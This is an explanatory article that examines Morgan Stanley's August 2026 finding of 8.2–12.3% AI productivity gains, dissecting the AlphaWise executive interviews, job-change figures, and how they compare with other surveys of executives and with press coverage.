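# Morgan Stanley's 2026 Finding of 8–12% Productivity Gains from AI

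## What Morgan Stanley published in August 2026

In August 2026, the American investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that companies in ten industry groups put their average productivity gain from artificial intelligence (AI) at between 8.2% and 12.3% over the previous 12 months. Productivity is the amount that a company or country produces from the labour and equipment it uses. When it rises, the same people can make more, or fewer people can make the same amount. Over decades, it largely determines how fast living standards can grow, so investors and economists want to know whether AI raises productivity in the companies that use it, and by how much.

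The figures take up part of one page in Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a 16-page report mostly about how boards and executives oversee their companies' use of AI. The bank's Institute for Sustainable Investing, founded in 2013, published the report. Morgan Stanley (2026) says the Institute aims to speed up the growth of sustainable finance.

The Institute states on the last page that the bank's Research Department did not prepare the report, and that it is not a research report under the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. But the productivity figures came from Morgan Stanley Research. Its survey and data unit, AlphaWise, ran the interviews, and the Institute cites a research note of 11 May 2026 as its source. A reader who wants more than that one page has to ask a Morgan Stanley representative for the note.

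Morgan Stanley has a stake in how investors see AI. It sells them research, and a conflict notice in its *AI Rate of Change* (2026) warned them that it does business with companies its analysts cover. It also stands to earn from AI construction through the financing described in its *How Banks Can Benefit From AI* (2026) and through the long-dated power and gas hedges that data centres need, as Becker reported in *AI boom turns Morgan Stanley into a hot commodity* (2026).

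### Four sources and what each supports

The Institute combined four kinds of evidence. It produced two itself, by analyzing data from ISS (Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that tracks company boards) and surveying executives. The other two came from AlphaWise.

| Source | Date | Size | Main claim that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS data on non-executive directors, the board members who oversee a company but do not manage it | June 2026 | Over 4,000 board appointments at S&P 500 companies | 68% of these companies have at least one such director with AI skills, and 24% have three or more |
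| AlphaWise interviews with senior executives | October 2025 and April 2026 | 935 and 808 interviews | Average net productivity gains of 8.2% to 12.3% in ten industry groups |
| AlphaWise analysis of earnings calls and conference appearances | Second quarter of 2026 | S&P 500 companies | 24% of companies mentioned at least one measurable benefit of AI |
| Institute survey of executives close to their company's AI governance | April 2026 | 200 companies with revenue above $100 million | Between 27% and 41% have each of five controls on AI models fully in place |

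Only the interviews measure productivity, and they rely on interviewees' own answers. The transcript analysis counts companies that mentioned a benefit but does not total the benefits. The other two sources are unrelated to the 8.2% and 12.3% figures.

At one point the Institute combines the sources, noting that some of the higher productivity averages come from groups such as Consumer Staples Distribution and Retail, although consumer staples companies have fewer directors with AI skills and talk less about AI in public. It suggests that boards in such sectors may come to need more AI expertise. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because none of the ten industry groups in the interviews belongs to Energy, Communication Services or Utilities, the sectors with the lowest shares of companies with three or more AI-skilled directors.

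The interviews also predated the August report by months. The first wave took place in October 2025 and the second in April 2026. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) had already reported an average of 11.5% for the first wave. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses* gives the second wave's average as 9.6%. The August report added the set of ten averages, shown side by side.

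### What the range means

An industry group, such as banks or semiconductor makers, is a category in GICS, a system that sorts listed companies by business. For each of the ten groups, AlphaWise averaged the gains that executives attributed to AI. The averages are 8.2%, 8.6%, 9.6%, 10.0%, 10.4%, 10.6%, 11.0%, 11.5%, 12.0% and 12.3%. The published range runs from the lowest average to the highest.

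The range "between 8.2% and 12.3%" is not a margin of error around a true effect of about 10%. A margin of error estimates how far an average might move if the pollster drew another sample in the same way. The Institute doesn't give one for these figures, or say how many interviews were in each group. An even split of the 1,743 interviews would put about 174 in each.

Individual companies' answers varied far more than the group averages did, so a typical company's gain could fall outside the range between the two numbers. In the first wave, Morgan Stanley found that nearly half of companies reported a gain of 1% to 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%.

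Morgan Stanley takes the narrow range of averages as a hint that the benefits of AI are more widespread than public company statements suggest. That may be right, but the averages alone can't show it, because they would also be similar if executives everywhere were making the same kind of rough estimate and settling on round numbers near 10%.

The ten numbers cover two different one-year periods. Executives surveyed in October 2025 looked back to late 2024, while those surveyed in April 2026 looked back to spring 2025. Each industry group appears in only one wave. The first wave averaged 11.5% and the second 9.6%, so the top of the range probably comes from the first wave and the bottom from the second. Differences between industries surveyed in different waves may partly reflect the different periods or samples.

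Morgan Stanley's finding applies to selected companies in selected industries, not to the whole economy. Its analysts chose industries they thought most likely to benefit from AI, along with some where investors were keenly interested in AI's effect on jobs. The first wave covered only companies in those industries that had been adopting AI for at least a year, as Rachel Fletcher, the bank's head of European sustainability research, explained in Morgan Stanley's podcast episode *AI at Work* (2026). Most had been doing so for more than two years. If half the companies in an industry fit that description and gained 10%, while the other half, equal in size, gained nothing, the industry as a whole would gain 5%. A national estimate would also have to weight each industry by its size and include the industries the analysts left out.

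### What a productivity gain is

Economists use "productivity" for two main quantities. *Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital (machines, buildings, software) explains. Buying staff better equipment usually raises a company's labour productivity, but it raises total factor productivity only if output grows by more than the equipment accounts for.

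Morgan Stanley calls its measure a "net productivity gain", but its public documents give no formula for it. They do not specify whether the gain is per worker or per hour, or what is subtracted to make it "net".

Suppose an office has ten people who each work 40 hours a week and together settle 900 insurance claims. The office earns $30 per claim and pays $40 per hour of work, leaving $11,000 a week before other costs. It then adopts an AI tool that costs $2,000 a week and cuts the time per claim by 10%, so the same 900 claims take 360 hours instead of 400. The result depends on how the office uses the 40 hours saved.

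| Use of the freed time | Claims settled | Hours worked | Claims per hour | Claims per worker | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 900 | 400 | 2.25 | 90 | $11,000 |
| Staff settle more claims | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 (+11.1%) | 100 (+11.1%) | $12,000 |
| No more claims arrive, and staff stay the same hours | 900 | 400 | 2.25 (no change) | 90 (no change) | $9,000 |
| Everyone works, and is paid for, 36 hours | 900 | 360 | 2.5 (+11.1%) | 90 (no change) | $10,600 |
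| One person leaves and the office hires no replacement | 900 | 360 | 2.5 (+11.1%) | 100 (+11.1%) | $10,600 |

The time saved per claim is 10% in every case with the tool. Output per hour rises by 11.1% in three of the four cases, output per worker in two, and profit in one. An executive in any of these offices could truthfully tell an interviewer that AI had made the staff about 10% more productive.

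Total factor productivity would give yet another number. A standard approximation is:

growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If the office that settles 1,000 claims had bought servers and software to run the tool, its capital per hour might have risen by 6%. With capital's share of income at one third, the extra capital would account for 2 percentage points of the 11.1% gain, and total factor productivity would have grown by about 9%.

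Survey answers about output, jobs and labour productivity can be checked against each other. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives what they expected from AI over the next three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Together, those changes would raise output per worker by about 1.5% (1.008 ÷ 0.993), close to the 1.4% productivity gain the executives predicted. Nearly half of that gain would come from having fewer workers.

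In Morgan Stanley's first wave, executives reported an 11.5% productivity gain and a net job loss of 4%. If they meant output per worker, the same arithmetic implies that AI raised their companies' output by about 7% in a single year (1.115 × 0.96 ≈ 1.07), which would be a very large effect. If they meant time saved on the tasks where staff use AI, the figure doesn't imply any particular change in output and is much easier to believe.

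### How the finding reached the press

Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), the summary it posted on its website on 27 August, covers the directors and the 200-executive survey but omits the 8–12% productivity range, which the bank itself did not put forward.

A day later, the Indian business outlet Business Today published *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* (2026), whose headline added that "governance needs to catch up". "Could deliver" presents the gains as a future possibility, but the executives were describing gains they believed their companies had already made. The article itself stated that AI "is delivering" gains of 8.2% to 12.3% "across industries". That wording omits that the figures are executives' own estimates, from industries the bank had selected. "Double digit" is fair for seven of the ten averages; the other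 three are below 10%.

Some of the confusion over tense began with Morgan Stanley's own wording. The Institute's list of key takeaways refers to "potential" for productivity gains. Later, the sentence "Productivity improvement could come in areas common to many industries" introduces findings about improvements that companies had already identified. A journalist working quickly could easily conclude that the gains were only a possibility.

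The second half of the headline, "needs to catch up", is Business Today's judgement, and the Institute's findings support it less well than the first half. The Institute found that many controls were unfinished, and 38% of the executives it surveyed said that pressure to adopt AI quickly was holding back their governance efforts. But it summarised the controls as "in place or in progress", and more than 90% of companies expected to implement each of the eight measures it asked about.

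The data also cannot really test the judgement that governance trails behind the gains, because that would require measuring both in the same companies. AlphaWise asked one set of executives about productivity, and the Institute asked a separate sample about controls. That second sample included executives from energy and utility companies, which the AlphaWise interviews did not cover. Nothing in the report indicates whether the companies with the largest gains have weaker or stronger controls than the rest.

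## The executive interviews behind the productivity figures

All ten averages come from online interviews that AlphaWise held in two waves, each covering five industries. In October 2025 it interviewed 935 executives in transportation, autos, consumer staples distribution and retail, health care equipment and services, and real estate. In April 2026 it interviewed 808 in banking, software, tech hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Morgan Stanley describes the April interviewees as C-suite professionals (such as chief executives and finance chiefs) with detailed knowledge of their company's AI strategy.

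Both waves covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia. Morgan Stanley's February 2026 article on the first wave omits the UK from its list of countries, and ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* repeated the shorter list in a story about British job losses. The omission looks like a mistake, because the August report includes the UK in both waves and Rachel Fletcher gave first-wave UK results in Morgan Stanley's podcast.

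### Which companies took part

The first wave of C-suite interviews included firms with fewer than 49 employees. The head of a 30-person property agency can probably see who uses AI and for what, while the head of a carmaker with 50,000 staff relies on reports from managers, some of whom asked for the AI budget. In its public descriptions of the survey, the bank doesn't explain how AlphaWise found these executives, which matters because many online surveys recruit from panels of people paid to answer questions.

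For the first wave, AlphaWise accepted only companies that had been adopting AI for at least a year. The Institute does not mention this condition in its description of the April wave. If AlphaWise dropped it, the second wave included newer adopters, which alone could have lowered the average.

The bank's analysts based "most likely to benefit from AI" on a ranking they made in August 2025, two months before the first interviews. They compared the savings and other benefits AI might bring to each industry with the profits they expected it to make in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that consumer staples distribution and retail, real estate management, and transportation were among the most exposed, with potential benefits above 100% of forecast earnings. Health care equipment and services, autos, and professional services also stood out, while semiconductors and hardware ranked lower. The analysts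 had already singled out all five first-wave industries in this ranking.

A ranking of this kind favours industries with large payrolls and thin profits. Suppose a grocery chain pays $100 million in wages and earns $20 million. If AI saves a tenth of the wage bill, the chain saves $10 million, or half of its earnings. A chip designer with the same wage bill and earnings of $200 million would also save $10 million, but that is only 5% of its earnings. An investor would care a great deal about the difference, although AI has helped the workers at both companies equally.

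A high ranking is a weak indicator of how much more each worker produces. Real estate ranked near the top, yet Morgan Stanley found that real estate companies reported the smallest productivity gains of the five first-wave industries, while health care companies reported the largest.

### The averages, and why they don't form a trend

The overall averages, 11.5% for the first wave and 9.6% for the second, show which of the ten industry averages probably belong to each wave. The five highest (10.6%, 11.0%, 11.5%, 12.0% and 12.3%) have a mean of 11.48%, which rounds to the first wave's figure. Replacing 10.6% with the next value down, 10.4%, would lower the mean to 11.44%, too low to round to 11.5%, and any other swap would lower it further. If AlphaWise did a similar number of interviews in each industry, the five highest averages must all come from the first wave. Health care would then be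 at 12.3% and real estate at 10.6%, with autos, transportation and consumer staples in between.

The remaining five averages range from 8.2% to 10.4%, with a mean of 9.36%, slightly below the published 9.6%. AlphaWise would get the higher figure if it did more interviews in the industries with larger gains, so the assumption of equal numbers of interviews per industry is probably only roughly right.

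| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 935, in October 2025 | 808, in April 2026 |
| Industries | Transportation, autos, consumer staples distribution and retail, health care equipment and services, real estate | Banks, software, tech hardware, semiconductors, professional services |
| Average productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Likely range of industry averages | 10.6% to 12.3% | 8.2% to 10.4% |
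| Jobs eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Vacancies left unfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net job change | −4% | −5% |

The waves cover different industries, and their 12-month periods overlap by about half a year, so the drop from 11.5% to 9.6% is not good evidence that the gains from AI are fading. Banks' gains, for example, could have risen from 6% in the year to October 2025 to 10% in the year to April 2026 without changing the published averages. To measure a trend, AlphaWise would have to ask the same industries the same question again, preferably at the same companies.

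The wave with software companies and chipmakers reported smaller gains than the wave with supermarkets and hauliers. This is surprising because software companies and chipmakers build much of the AI that everyone else uses, and might be expected to use it well. The averages fit two possible explanations. Software companies may have made their easiest gains before the 12-month period began, or their executives may know the technology better and give more cautious answers.

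Differences between countries were also modest. In the first wave, Morgan Stanley found the largest gains in Australia and the smallest in Germany. American companies averaged 10.8%, and Fletcher put European ones at 10% to 11%. British companies alone averaged 11.5%, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal. That fits Fletcher's figure if German companies averaged about 9% or 10%. In the second wave, the UK had the highest gain of the five countries, at 10.3%, according to Pound Sterling Live.

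### How much depends on the answer bands

The bank has publicly reported the first-wave answers only in three broad bands, which cover roughly 95% of companies. The rest presumably saw no gain, saw a loss or didn't know.

The average can be rebuilt from these bands by assigning one value to all the companies in each. The table uses 48% for the "nearly half" of companies that the bank put in the lowest band and 33% for the "about a third" in the middle one. The remaining 5% count as zero. The values for the top band are guesses because it has no upper limit.

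| Reported gain | Share of companies | If all were near the bottom of their band | If all were near the middle | If all were near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no answer | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 48% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 11% to 20% | 33% | 11% | 15.5% | 20% |
| More than 20% | 14% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **about 7%** | **about 11%** | **about 16%** |

The middle column gives 11.3%, close to the published 11.5%, but the same answers are compatible with any average from about 7% to about 16%. The public documents don't specify whether executives gave a number or picked a band. If they gave numbers, 11.5% is the average of their answers. If they picked bands, the bank had to assign a value to each band, and the precision of the 11.5% figure reflects that choice more than anything the executives knew.

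The top band affects the average most. It contains only one company in seven, but at an assumed gain of 25% each, those companies account for almost a third of the average. Assuming 35% instead would raise the average by 1.4 percentage points, which is most of the difference between the two waves. Slightly more than half of companies reported a gain of 10% or less, so the median gain was probably at or just under 10%, which is below the average.

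The bands also give a rough idea of how much of the variation between industries is chance. They imply that individual answers had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 8 percentage points. An even split of the first wave would put 187 interviews in each industry. If AlphaWise had drawn those companies at random, each industry's average would have a margin of error of plus or minus 1.1 points or so. Five industries with the same true gain would then usually show a gap of about 1.3 points between the highest and the lowest, compared with a gap of probably 1.7 points in the first wave.

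Health care's lead over real estate may therefore mean very little. The numbers support not much more than the Institute's own description, that gains were "broadly similar" across industries.

### Where in the company the gains were

The Institute lists the areas in which American companies identified improvements over the previous 12 months.

| Area | Share of US companies naming it |
|---|---|
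| IT and software development | 59% |
| Customer service | 50% |
| Marketing | 46% |
| Operations and supply chain | 41% |
| Finance | 30% |
| Sales | 30% |
| Research and development | 26% |
| Legal and compliance | 26% |
| Human resources | 26% |
| Engineering | 23% |

These are shares of companies, so the 59% for software development doesn't measure how much faster programmers worked. Morgan Stanley found broadly similar answers in the two sets of industries, which makes the list more interesting than if only software firms had put programming at the top.

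The percentages add up to 357%, so the average company named between three and four of the ten areas. An executive asked about "productivity gains from AI" could reasonably give a figure for the whole company or for only the affected areas. Suppose those areas account for 40% of the company's working time. If 10.8%, the American average in the first wave, refers to the whole company, the affected areas would need a gain of about 27%. If it refers only to those areas, the gain for the whole company would be about 4%.

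Fletcher's account of how American companies use AI makes the narrower reading easier to believe. Common uses in the first wave included search, content generation, dashboards and virtual agents. These tools speed up particular tasks, but a person who saves an hour on a report won't necessarily produce more that week.

### Jobs lost and jobs added

AlphaWise also asked executives about jobs, and their answers can be used to test the productivity figures. In the first wave, executives said AI had led them to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled, and they reported new hires of 18%. These figures give a net loss of 5%, but the bank reported 4%. The difference is due to rounding, as the country figures in ITPro help to show.

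| First wave | Jobs eliminated or left unfilled | New hires | Net job change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |
| Simple average | 22.4% | 18.2% | −4.2% |

The simple average matches the published 4% loss, but it gives Australia as much weight as the United States, which has many times more workers. An average weighted by each country's workforce would be closer to the American gain of 2%. The "global" loss of 4% is therefore best understood as an average across a sample of companies, and it does not mean that AI removed 4% of the jobs in these industries worldwide.

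Company size raises the same problem. Firms with fewer than 49 employees reported a net job gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net loss of 15%, the largest of any size group. If a firm of 40 and a firm of 800 had those results, the average of their percentages would be a loss of 5.5%, but together they would have lost 14% of their jobs. The bank doesn't say in its public documents whether AlphaWise weighted companies by size when it averaged the job or productivity figures.

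The second wave had larger movements in both directions and a net loss of 5%. Germany went from a loss of 4% to a gain of 1%, and the UK from a loss of 8% to a loss of 6%. The two waves covered different industries, so neither change shows that conditions in the country improved. The UK did worse than average in both waves, which is a more reliable finding because it held across two separate sets of industries. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal attributes the UK's worse results to hiring. British companies cut or declined to refill about as many jobs as companies elsewhere but hired fewer people.

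In the first wave, companies eliminated or left unfilled more early-career jobs than jobs at any other level. Workers with two to ten years of experience were the most likely to be retrained or moved to a different role. Across all levels, companies had retrained 27% of their employees in 12 months. Pound Sterling Live reported that employees with less than ten years' experience were the most exposed in the second wave.

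The gross figures are hard to accept as they stand. Going by the second-wave averages, a company with 1,000 jobs would have eliminated 120, left 150 unfilled and hired 220 people in a single year, all because of AI. That is 490 changes for a net loss of 50 jobs. Companies hire and lose people every year, and many executives probably attributed some of this ordinary turnover to AI.

Morgan Stanley's February article states that AI adoption "had led to" the elimination of 11% of jobs, but Fletcher said two weeks later that AI "contributed to" it. An executive who closes a struggling call centre and buys a chatbot could agree with the second statement and not the first. The public documents do not include the question the executives were asked, so readers cannot tell which statement they agreed with.

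Other evidence from 2026 points to smaller effects on jobs. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% of respondents to a broader survey reported workforce reductions, and two-thirds reported little or no change because of AI. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs: Limited Disruption So Far* notes that law firms still hire many junior associates even though AI now does much of the drafting and document review.

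### What the two sets of answers imply together

If productivity means output per worker, the first wave's productivity gain and job loss together imply that AI raised output by about 7% in a year. The same calculation gives a stranger result for individual countries.

| Group | Productivity gain | Net job change | Implied change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, all countries | 11.5% | −4% | +7.0% |
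| First wave, UK | 11.5% | −8% | +2.6% |
| First wave, US | 10.8% | +2% | +13.0% |
| Second wave, all countries | 9.6% | −5% | +4.1% |
| Second wave, UK | 10.3% | −6% | +3.7% |

Multiplying averages like this is approximate, but the error is far too small to explain the gap between the first-wave figures for Britain and America. Executives in the two countries reported nearly the same productivity gain from the same technology in the same five industries. If they meant output per worker, AI raised production by 13% at the American companies and by less than 3% at the British ones. Some of that difference could be real, and demand may have been stronger in America. But it would be extraordinary for AI alone to add 13% in one year to what a supermarket chain sells or a haulier delivers. More likely, the executives were thinking of time saved on particular tasks, or they answered the productivity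 and jobs questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

Carmakers present a different problem, because their productivity gain may not have come from AI. They reported the largest net job loss in the first wave, 10%, and their productivity gain was probably between 11% and 12%. Together these figures imply that output barely changed. Fletcher suggested that the job losses at European carmakers, which reached 13%, might reflect "persistent sales weakness" as well as cost cutting driven by AI. A company short of orders can raise its output per worker without AI by cutting staff who weren't busy.

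The bank uses the word "net" loosely, though a clear definition might have settled some of this. In the February article, it reports an 11.5% increase in "net productivity" in one place and an 11.5% increase in productivity in another. The closest the August report comes to a definition is a chart title that attributes the net increase to the company's use of AI over the previous year.

For jobs, "net" means additions minus losses. If it means the same for productivity, AlphaWise subtracted the losses at companies where AI lowered productivity from the gains elsewhere. Few companies reported no gain, so this would hardly change the average. "Net" could also mean that each executive subtracted the time staff spent learning the tools and correcting AI's mistakes. That would be a much stricter measure, especially in a year when companies retrained more than a quarter of their employees. Or executives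 could have subtracted the cost of the software, which would make the answer closer to a measure of profit. An executive who reads "net productivity" in an online questionnaire, with no definition, could reasonably choose any of these meanings.

### What executives can know about their own gains

To estimate how AI has affected productivity, an executive needs to know how much the company produced per worker this year and how much it would have produced without AI. The first number is in the accounts, but the second can only be estimated. A company can do this by giving the tools to some teams before others and comparing the two groups. AlphaWise may well have interviewed executives whose companies had done this, but the published averages give their answers the same weight as those of executives who relied on impressions.

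Averaging 935 answers largely cancels out random errors in the executives' guesses, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If executives tend to overestimate the gains, the average will be too high however many of them AlphaWise interviews.

These executives may have overstated the gains because they were close to their company's AI strategy, and a gain of zero would reflect badly on decisions that many of them had made. They also rely on what staff tell them, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives on similar questions for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Weitz, one of the team, reports that measured gains lag behind the improvements executives perceive.

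Rebecca Hinds, who heads a research institute at the workplace AI company Glean, told ITPro that executives at companies in the first wave were treating their investment in AI tools as permission to cut staff, "often before demonstrating genuine productivity gains". If she is right, some of the reported job losses came from hopes about AI, and managers may have reported productivity gains partly to justify cuts they had already decided on.

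The answers on jobs offer some reassurance that executives weren't just telling the bank what it wanted to hear. In September 2025, Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* had argued that AI could have a net positive effect on employment growth. A month later, the interviews showed a net job loss, and Stephen Byrd, the bank's global head of thematic and sustainability research, said that its size "surprised us". The productivity result did not test the bank's expectations in the same way, since its analysts had chosen the industries because they expected AI to help them.

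Executives' estimates are still useful. An executive who believes AI has made the company 10% more productive will buy more of it and may hire fewer people, even if the belief is wrong. Executives also know things that accounts don't record, such as which departments adopted the tools. The ranking of functions above is probably more reliable than the 11.5%, because executives only had to notice where work had improved, not estimate by how much.

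### A worst case for jobs and a best case for productivity

Byrd said the first-wave job figures "likely represent the worst-case scenario for workforce impact", because, as Fletcher explained, AlphaWise had interviewed only established adopters. Companies that have only just started using AI, or haven't started, should have lost fewer jobs to it.

The bank did not extend this caveat to productivity in its public accounts of the first wave, but the same reasoning applies. If companies with long experience of AI show its largest effects on jobs, they should also show its largest effects on output. An investor who discounts the 4% job loss as an extreme case has no good reason to accept the 11.5% productivity gain as typical.

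This matters more if the one-year condition excluded many companies. In samples meant to represent firms in general in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, Yotzov and colleagues found that around 70% actively use AI. If all of those firms had gained 11.5% and the rest nothing, the average across equally sized firms would be about 8%. The true figure would presumably be lower, because some of the 70% had only recently started using AI.

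The sample may also leave out companies where AI failed. A firm that tried AI in 2024, got nothing from it and gave up would not have been adopting it for a year or more by October 2025. The bank's February article describes productivity gains as "nearly universal", which one would expect in a sample of companies that chose to continue.

The sample of established adopters could also understate what AI does for companies in their first year with it, if early gains are usually the largest. AlphaWise asked only about the past 12 months, and a company in its third year with AI may have made its biggest improvements in the first. A company that has just automated its customer service could therefore report a larger gain for the year than an established adopter. But new adopters also have to train staff, reorganise work and put up with mistakes, which reduces first-year gains. AlphaWise could test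 this with its existing interviews by comparing companies that had used AI for one to two years with those that had used it for longer.

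## What other surveys of executives found

Executives in other surveys reported far smaller gains from AI than those AlphaWise interviewed. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, who reported an average productivity gain from AI of 0.29% over three years. The average in AlphaWise's first wave was 11.5% over one year, about 40 times as much.

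The surveys differ in the companies they covered, the people who answered and the question they were given. The survey data give a rough idea of how much some of these differences matter. Together, the differences explain part of the gap, but a large part remains unexplained.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues added the same questions about AI to four existing business surveys. Central banks run three of them, and Macquarie University runs the fourth, in Australia.

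| Country | Who runs the survey | When executives answered | Firms reporting no effect on productivity | Average effect, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | November 2025 | 91% | 0.24% | 2.25% |
| United Kingdom | Bank of England | November 2025 to January 2026 | 89% | 0.29% | 1.86% |
| Germany | Deutsche Bundesbank | January 2026 | 91% | 0.24% | 0.87% |
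| Australia | Macquarie University | December 2025 | 79% | 0.49% | 0.92% |
| **All four** | | | **89%** | **0.29%** | **1.44%** |

The organisers built these panels to represent firms in general, whether or not they use AI. The British team draws firms at random from those with at least ten employees, telephones them to confirm a senior executive's job, and invites that executive to answer online. The Atlanta Fed also recruits by telephone and verifies respondents' identities. Neither survey pays participants. The Bundesbank draws its sample from the German business register.

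The researchers asked how adopting AI had changed each company's sales per employee over the past three years. Executives could choose a large increase (more than 5%), a small increase, no effect, a small decrease or a large decrease. To calculate averages, the researchers counted small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%.

The 11% of firms that reported any effect must have had mostly small gains, because the overall average of 0.29% works out to about 2.6% per affected firm (0.29 ÷ 0.11). The American, British and German results give more weight to firms with more employees, so the low average doesn't come from many tiny firms outweighing a few large ones.

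Counting every gain above 5% as 7.5% could understate the gains of some very successful firms, but there can't be many of them. If no more than 2% of firms reported a loss, an average of 0.29% means that at most about 2% had gains above 5%. Counting those gains as 20% instead would raise the average to about 0.6%.

Executives expected more from the next three years. A quarter of firms expected a small increase in sales per employee and 12% expected a large one. American executives were the most optimistic, expecting a gain of 2.25% over the three years. That is about a fifth of the 10.8% that American executives in AlphaWise's first wave believed they had already gained in a single year.

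The results differ just as much on jobs. More than 90% of firms in the four panels reported no effect on employment over three years, and the average effect was zero. AlphaWise's first wave showed a net loss of 4% in one year. Britain did worst in both surveys, with a loss of 0.14% in the four panels and 8% in AlphaWise.

Yotzov and colleagues found that the sales and employment reported by firms in the American and British panels had tracked official national statistics for about ten years. This is good evidence that respondents know how much their companies sell, but much weaker evidence that they know how much AI contributed, because there is no official figure to check that answer against.

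The survey design could also bias the average towards zero. The five answer options did not include "don't know", so an executive who did not know how AI had affected sales may have ticked "no effect".

The researchers also asked about 3,000 American employees how AI had affected their workplaces. The employees put the gain in sales per worker at 0.49% over three years, twice the American executives' figure but far below Morgan Stanley's 8–12%.

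### What 734 finance chiefs reported

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues is a closer comparison because they asked about output per worker over the past 12 months. The respondents were American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs).

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 734 responses, according to their *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”*. Between 11 November and 8 December 2025, they received 602 from the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The other 132 came from Duke alumni and from financial executives at companies linked to an industry association or Nasdaq. About 45% of the CFO panel's recently active members responded. The median company had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million, and 59% of companies had spent money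 on AI in the past year.

The researchers measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue. If an executive reported that AI had raised revenue by 3% and cut employment by 1%, the implied productivity gain would be about 4%.

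| Average change that executives attributed to AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, as their other answers implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The perceived gain of 1.8% is less than a sixth of AlphaWise's 11.5%, although the two questions covered nearly the same subject and period. The median perceived gain for 2025 was zero, so at least half of the companies perceived little or no gain. Company size made little difference, with an average of 2.1% at companies with 500 or more employees and 1.7% at smaller ones.

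The two surveys' answers differ across the whole range of companies, so the gap isn't due to a few outliers. At most one in ten finance chiefs reported a gain above 10%, compared with about 47% of companies in AlphaWise's first wave. An average company in that wave would have ranked in the top tenth of the finance chiefs' survey.

Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra capital per worker, such as equipment, accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain. Most companies in the survey rented AI through subscriptions and services, which don't add to the capital on their books. The researchers count nearly all of the rest as total factor productivity, but they measured revenue, not physical output. If AI helped a company raise its prices, the extra revenue would also count as higher productivity.

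Baslandze and colleagues found that companies that had invested in AI to improve products or reach customers tended to have larger implied gains. They found no such consistent link for companies that mainly wanted to cut labour costs.

### Why perceived gains were three times the implied ones

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between 1.8% and 0.6% probably reflects a delay. Staff may finish tasks faster with AI but spend much of the time they save learning the tools and reorganising their work. Improvements in quality may also take time to increase sales. Economists described a similar pattern with computers, which companies considered important long before computers had much effect on productivity statistics.

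They support this explanation by comparing years. The gains that executives perceived in 2025 closely match the gains implied by their forecasts for 2026 in all four broad sectors of the economy, as one would expect if revenue followed about a year later.

But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same executives supplied both numbers. A finance chief who believes AI has made staff 3% more productive will naturally forecast that revenue will soon catch up. The forecast shows that executives believe revenue lags behind productivity gains, but only revenue figures for 2026 could show whether they were right.

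Executives also tend to overestimate AI's near-term effect on headcount. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. When McKinsey repeated the survey in 2026, only 14% reported that it had.

Some of the gap could also come from the answer options. The researchers counted any change under 1%, labeled "little to no change", as zero. Suppose AI raised a company's revenue by 0.6% and cut its employment by 0.6%, so output per worker rose by 1.2%. An accurate finance chief would choose "little to no change" for both revenue and employment, which gives an implied gain of zero. For output per worker, the same person would choose the band from 1% to 5%, which counts as 3%.

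Baslandze and colleagues tried counting each band at its lower or upper end, and the gap remained. Either way, changes too small for the lowest band would still go uncounted. This probably explains only part of the 1.2-point gap, but it means the gap isn't a clean measure of either delay or optimism.

Some time savings may also never turn into revenue, as in the claims office described earlier when no more claims arrived.

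### Surveys that counted companies instead of measuring gains

Several other surveys measured the share of respondents who said AI had helped at all, which is easy to confuse with the size of a gain. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Of these, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also described its value as significant.

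In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. The two results are compatible, because saving time doesn't raise profit if the software costs as much as the time is worth. About one in five said running costs were already limiting their organisation's use of AI.

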